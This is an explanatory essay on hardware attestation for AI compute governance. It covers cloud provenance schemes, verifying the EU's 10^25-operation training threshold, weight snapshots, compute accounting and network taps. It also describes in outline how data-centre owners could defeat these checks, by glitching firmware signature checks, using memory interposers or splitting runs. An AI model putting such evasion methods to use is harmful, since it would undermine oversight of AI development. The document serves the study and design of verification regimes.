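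Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues an ordinary digital certificate for each CPU identifier and can revoke it without waiting for the manufacturer. In his tests the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. He notes that DCEA needs several hundred milliseconds for the TPM, and that TPMs have had vulnerabilities of their own. The vulnerabilities are the stronger argument against using a TPM, because few relying parties would notice a delay of half a second.

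The signatures in POE and TEE Anchor show who vouches for a machine but not how well that party guards it. Rezabek and colleagues add that proof of ownership doesn't show what software the host is running. A malicious provider could run an altered hypervisor on properly endorsed hardware and use it to attack the VMs. They suggest combining POE with DCEA to identify the owner and check the hypervisor.

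Some clouds already use other signatures to show that a VM is running on their machines. On Microsoft's Azure, a certificate for the VM's virtual TPM leads back to Microsoft. But in this setup, the launch measurement in the TDX quote covers an intermediate layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer's kernel appears only in the virtual TPM's records. According to the Ritual post, Microsoft has published this layer's source code but offers no way to confirm that the running version matches it. To get this evidence of location, the customer has to trust more of Microsoft's software.

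### When the owner is the suspect

The next table compares the repairs. In every row, the relying party also has to trust the CPU's maker.

| Repair | What it adds | Who else the relying party must trust | How an operator could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | Evidence linking the VM to a TPM that the provider has certified | The TPM's maker and the cloud provider | Tamper with a certified server, or forge a quote that names a rented server's TPM key |
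| Proof of Cloud | An outside record of the CPU's location | The Alliance's members | Get a private machine listed, or open a listed machine later |
| POE | The owner's signature for the CPU | The owner | Endorse a machine and then extract its key |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation's certificate for the CPU | That organisation | Extract the key from a certified machine |

All four can help a cloud customer who trusts a large provider's physical security and wants to exclude servers on strangers' premises. They would have made the attack on dstack harder, unless the attackers had stolen the key from a machine on an approved list.

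An inspector can't rely on an owner's signature in the same way, because the owner is the suspect. POE would at least make the owner declare its CPUs, so a quote from an undeclared CPU would need an explanation. The inspector would need a different signer for evidence of physical security. TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue certificates, so an inspectorate could certify the CPUs it had examined itself. Rezabek and colleagues similarly suggest that an independent authority could vouch for servers outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors.

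The inspectorate would also have to record which GPUs were in each server, because none of the four repairs identifies the GPU. It could then detect a report borrowed from another server's H100. The enclosure would still have to keep the owner away from the memory slots for as long as the certificate was valid, because an attack like DDRop would leave both the CPU and GPU identifiers correct.

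## Checking a limit on training compute with attested accelerators

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as the additions and multiplications in a neural network. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a data centre exceeded that number in a single training run.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. Training doesn't sustain that rate, because the chips often wait for data, so assume that they reach 40% of it. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s then perform

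10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the threshold.

### 300,000 matching reports

If every chip signs an attestation report every day, the inspector has 300,000 reports at the end of the month. The GPU measures its firmware at start-up and not its workload, so apart from nonces and signatures, the reports could be identical in all of these cases:

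| Use of the chips for 30 days | Total operations | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| One training run on all 10,000 | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| Five unrelated runs on 2,000 each | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Serving models to customers | Depends on demand | None |
| Idle | Almost none | None |

The reports identify each chip, so the inspector can count the declared chips and calculate an upper limit on the computation they could have done. At full speed, about 3,900 H100s can perform 10²⁵ half-precision operations in 30 days. A site with 2,000 could not have done this in a month, provided it had no undeclared chips, but could have in two. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast. Because the threshold applies to a run's total operations, however long it takes, a chip count can rule out a run above the threshold only at small sites.

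At a larger site, the inspector has to check the owner's account of what the chips did. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two ways the owner could lie. The owner could claim that 80% of the computing went to inference when all of it went to training, which in the paper's example would reduce the declared training to 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The owner could also present one long run as several unrelated runs, even though each started from the weights the previous one produced.

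### Snapshots and repeated training steps

Most governance proposals that use attestation add a mechanism that records the computation. They use attestation to check that this recorder is genuine, rather than to identify the computation itself.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the GPU's own firmware do the recording:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy.
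2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals.
3. The inspector picks some chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks for the matching weights and transcript.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats a few segments of the training and compares the results with the transcript.

The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each copy.

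Repeating a training step can catch a false claim that a hash of the GPU program alone would miss. In the earlier example, the weights went from 3 and 4 to 2.9 and 3.8. If the owner claimed that the learning rate was zero, repeating the step with that rate would leave the weights at 3 and 4, and the mismatch would show that the claim was false.

Real training doesn't repeat exactly, because of small variations in the hardware, so the check has to accept a small difference ε:

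‖declared weights − repeated weights‖ < ε.

This tolerance gives a dishonest owner some room to cheat. Shavit cites attacks that fooled an earlier method of this kind, which was meant to prove who had trained a model. His own problem is harder, because the owner knows the true transcript and may use more computing power to produce a false one than the original run took. He left finding a secure and efficient check as an open problem. To guard against split runs, he suggested requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short declared seed, so that weights carried over from an earlier run would not pass as a fresh start.

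Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. The chance that a chip has saved at least one in t days is then

1 − e^(−0.1t).

A snapshot from before the run passed the limit proves nothing, since the owner might have stopped there. In the example, the run passes 10²⁵ only 18 hours before it ends, and each chip has about a 7% chance of saving a snapshot in that time. To have a 90% chance of finding one, the inspector needs

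ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.072) ≈ 31 chips.

If the run continued for another 30 days, about 95% of the chips would hold such a snapshot, so one chip would probably be enough. If the owner had 100,000 chips and used only 10,000 of them for this longer run, the inspector would need 24.

These are small numbers for a single site. For the whole world, Shavit estimated that catching training runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspections if the chips were as fast as he assumed.

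In this scheme, a report of the chip's boot measurements can show that it loaded the firmware version that takes snapshots. Shavit adds protection against reinstalling older signed versions that don't take them. He also wants the chip to attest early, because an owner could otherwise install the snapshot firmware just before an inspection.

The report would still not show whether the firmware kept taking snapshots after start-up. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, and it can't easily distinguish neural-network training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring.

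### Counters, accounts and signed logs

A simpler recorder would count operations. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, but the firmware could in principle keep a count inside the chip and sign only the monthly total. That total would reveal much less than detailed readings.

In the example, each chip's total would be about 1.03 × 10²¹. This would distinguish a busy month from an idle one, but not one run on 10,000 chips from five runs on 2,000 chips each, because the totals would be the same.

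*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests "compute accounting" to fill this gap. The owner produces a signed receipt for every job, and the receipts have to add up to the data centre's capacity. If they do, and none of the jobs exceeded the limit, the data centre had no capacity left for a secret run that did.

The difficulty is deciding what the receipts should add up to. At full speed, the 10,000 chips could perform 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. An honest owner running at 40% would account for 1.03 × 10²⁵ and leave 1.54 × 10²⁵ unexplained, which is more than the limit. A secret job could not use all of that capacity, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but the inspector would not know how much it could use. It might be better to account for time instead of operations. The month contains 7.2 million chip-hours,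 and the owner would have to assign each one to a declared job or show that the chip was idle. The inspector would then have to check that each declared job needed its hours.

Signed logs of software could help an inspector check a limit on training compute. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing records of how someone trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, and a session key signs the code and data that it loads afterwards. An auditor with the full log could see what the job was. But the owner can also run a job with software that keeps no log, so the inspector still needs to account for all the chips' time.

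*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this kind of workload attestation on accelerators still needs research and development before governments could rely on it. It considers Nvidia's confidential computing on the H100 the most relevant current product, because the protected environment is on the accelerator itself. That emphasis on the accelerator is misleading for a limit on training, because nearly all the evidence about the job would come from the confidential VM on the CPU.

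Another group of proposals would let a regulator disable chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security), argues for security features on AI chips to complement export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an up-to-date licence. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain common security features.

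An inspector can withhold a licence, although the licence itself measures nothing. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the chips followed the rules. An owner who claimed the chips were broken would then lose the use of them.

### Counting one run across many chips

Counting compute for each training run, as well as for each chip, requires tracking data as it moves between chips. Petrie and Aarne develop a method for this using flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposed addition to AI accelerators. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In the strongest design, everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor.

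Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the accelerators that have contributed to its current data, with a count of operations for each. It sends this list with any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any accelerators missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any accelerator on both lists.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back.

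| Step | List of contributions | Simple running total |
|---|---|---|
| A sends to B | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A combines this with its own count | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 |

The list gives the correct total of 3,000, while the running total counts A's work twice.

In the data centre, a model trained on all the chips would come with a list of 10,000 entries adding up to 1.03 × 10²⁵. If the owner had trained five separate models instead, each model's list would have 2,000 entries adding up to 2.1 × 10²⁴. This method can therefore distinguish the two cases, which ordinary counters can't. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the list would take about 30 bytes per accelerator, which is 0.3 MB for all 10,000.

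An owner could try to hide earlier operations from the count by exporting half-trained weights and bringing them back disguised as new training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor approve incoming data, or that the system delay it. In their example, the system stops every run at 10²⁶ operations and holds outside data for three months. Reaching 10²⁷ operations by restarting from saved weights would then take at least 30 months.

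The list is only as accurate as the count for each accelerator, which might come from performance counters, from the programs the chip receives, or from its power use. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the guarantee processor repeat a random share of the calculations. The processor would need roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power to do this well.

No H100 has such a processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into new accelerators would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They consider a modified network card a quicker option. But on an HGX H100 board, NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network cards, so such a card would probably have to treat the whole server as one accelerator, with the enclosure around all of it.

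### Limits and taps on the network

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so several proposals restrict those links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea called "Fixed Set". Petrie and Aarne suggest enforcing it with encryption, so that only approved GPUs can read each other's data.

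This limits the speed of a training run but not its total compute. A group of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 293 days, so the rule would also need a time limit. An owner might use hidden devices to connect two supposedly separate groups, which Petrie and Aarne list among the likely attacks.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid relying on the accelerators altogether. They would put a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and gives the inspector only the hashes, while the owner has to keep the data. The inspector later picks some hashes, and the owner sends the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks find at least one with a probability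 of

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

No processor in the device has to be trusted by both the owner and the inspector. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the owner see everything that goes to the inspector.

The taps are meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building, though they don't prevent the run itself. If the owner served the secret model to customers from inside, its answers should not match a replay with the declared model. But someone could carry the weights out on a disk, so the design assumes physical monitoring of the site.

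Cankaya and colleagues refer to designs in which the owner repeats the computation on attested hardware in the replay facility. Attestation seems better suited to this setting, because both sides can guard one small facility together more easily than the inspector can guard 10,000 chips in the owner's buildings.

| Addition | What it shows | Measured component it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counter | How much work each chip did | GPU firmware that keeps the count |
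| Signed software log | Which code and data a job loaded | CPU security firmware, the VM's kernel and logger, GPU firmware |
| Licence | Nothing directly | GPU firmware that checks the licence |
| Weight snapshots | Parts of a model at random moments | GPU firmware that takes them |
| Repeated training steps | Whether the declared data and settings produce the declared weights | Firmware behind the snapshots, which tie the transcript to the chips |
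| Shared list of operations | How much work went into one model | Firmware of the guarantee processor |
| Limit on linked chips | The largest group that can train together | Firmware that enforces the limit |
| Taps on outside links | Whether traffic matches the declared work | None on the accelerators, but possibly attested hardware for the replay |

### When the owner has the hardware in hand

In every row except the last, the party under inspection possesses the measured firmware. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation and its checks on firmware signatures. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. The altered firmware could then skip the snapshots or the licence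 check. Measured boot might still expose the change, unless the attacker also controlled the code that takes the measurement.

Shavit proposes physically inspecting the chips and adding tamper-evident packaging. He argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. If the owner has altered all 10,000 chips and each examination has only a 10% chance of finding the damage, examining 22 chips would still give a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

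That calculation fails if the attack leaves no damage. The owner can remove an interposer like those in TEE.fail or DDRop before the inspector arrives. These attacks, which came after Shavit's paper, target the CPU, so they weaken signed software logs. They also weaken his fallback for accelerators that can't attest their own firmware, which is to attach each one permanently to a CPU that can. Snapshots signed by the GPU itself are less exposed, since none of the cheap attacks extracts an H100's key.

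How much this matters depends on the owner. Under domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne expect a company to cheat only if it can avoid detection, and to involve few employees because any of them might report it. They point out that Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests nevertheless involved dozens of people. A state that breaks a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, and it might have helped design the hardware it wants to defeat. Petrie and Aarne judged in April 2025 that logging software protected by the CPU might be secure enough for domestic rules, but probably not against a sophisticated owner with free physical access. TEE.fail appeared six months later and makes such software seem less adequate even for domestic rules.

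Future chips could be harder to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a physical attack on a single weak point could defeat licensing firmware. It proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which checks the licence separately. An attacker would have to disable a great many of them, but the design can't be added to H100s already in use.

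A sealed enclosure is also hard to keep sealed, because large clusters break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Not every fault requires a technician, but each repair gives the owner a reason to open an enclosure.

### The case for attestation alongside inspections

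Most supporters of these schemes don't claim that attestation would be enough by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, four included checks on the chips, and three included repeating declared workloads. Petrie and colleagues also say that early FlexHEG devices will probably need occasional physical inspections in practice.

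The argument for including attestation is that it makes cheating harder and more likely to fail. Without it, an owner who wanted to hide the 10²⁵ run could edit a log. With signed logs, snapshots and power measurements, the owner would have to falsify all of them consistently, on thousands of chips, for a month. Petrie and Aarne add that inspectors could keep the logs and examine them again years later with better methods, which might reveal a deception they had missed.

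This argument is persuasive when applied to a company with many employees and a reputation to lose. It is weaker where one stolen key can sign for many machines, because cheating then gets no harder as the number of chips grows. It also requires measurements the owner can't adjust, such as power readings from the inspector's own meter.

Koopmanschap and Barten go further and expect a combination of resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip checks and repeated workloads to be technically sufficient at known sites. Their main reason is that inspectors who still had doubts could have the whole building's power cut off. That would work even if every attestation report were false, though nobody has yet tested such a regime on a working data centre.

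They consider undeclared sites the greater danger. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. The data centre in the example is right at that limit. Half as many chips in an ordinary-looking building could perform the same 10²⁵ operations in two months, and the inspector would receive no attestation reports from them.
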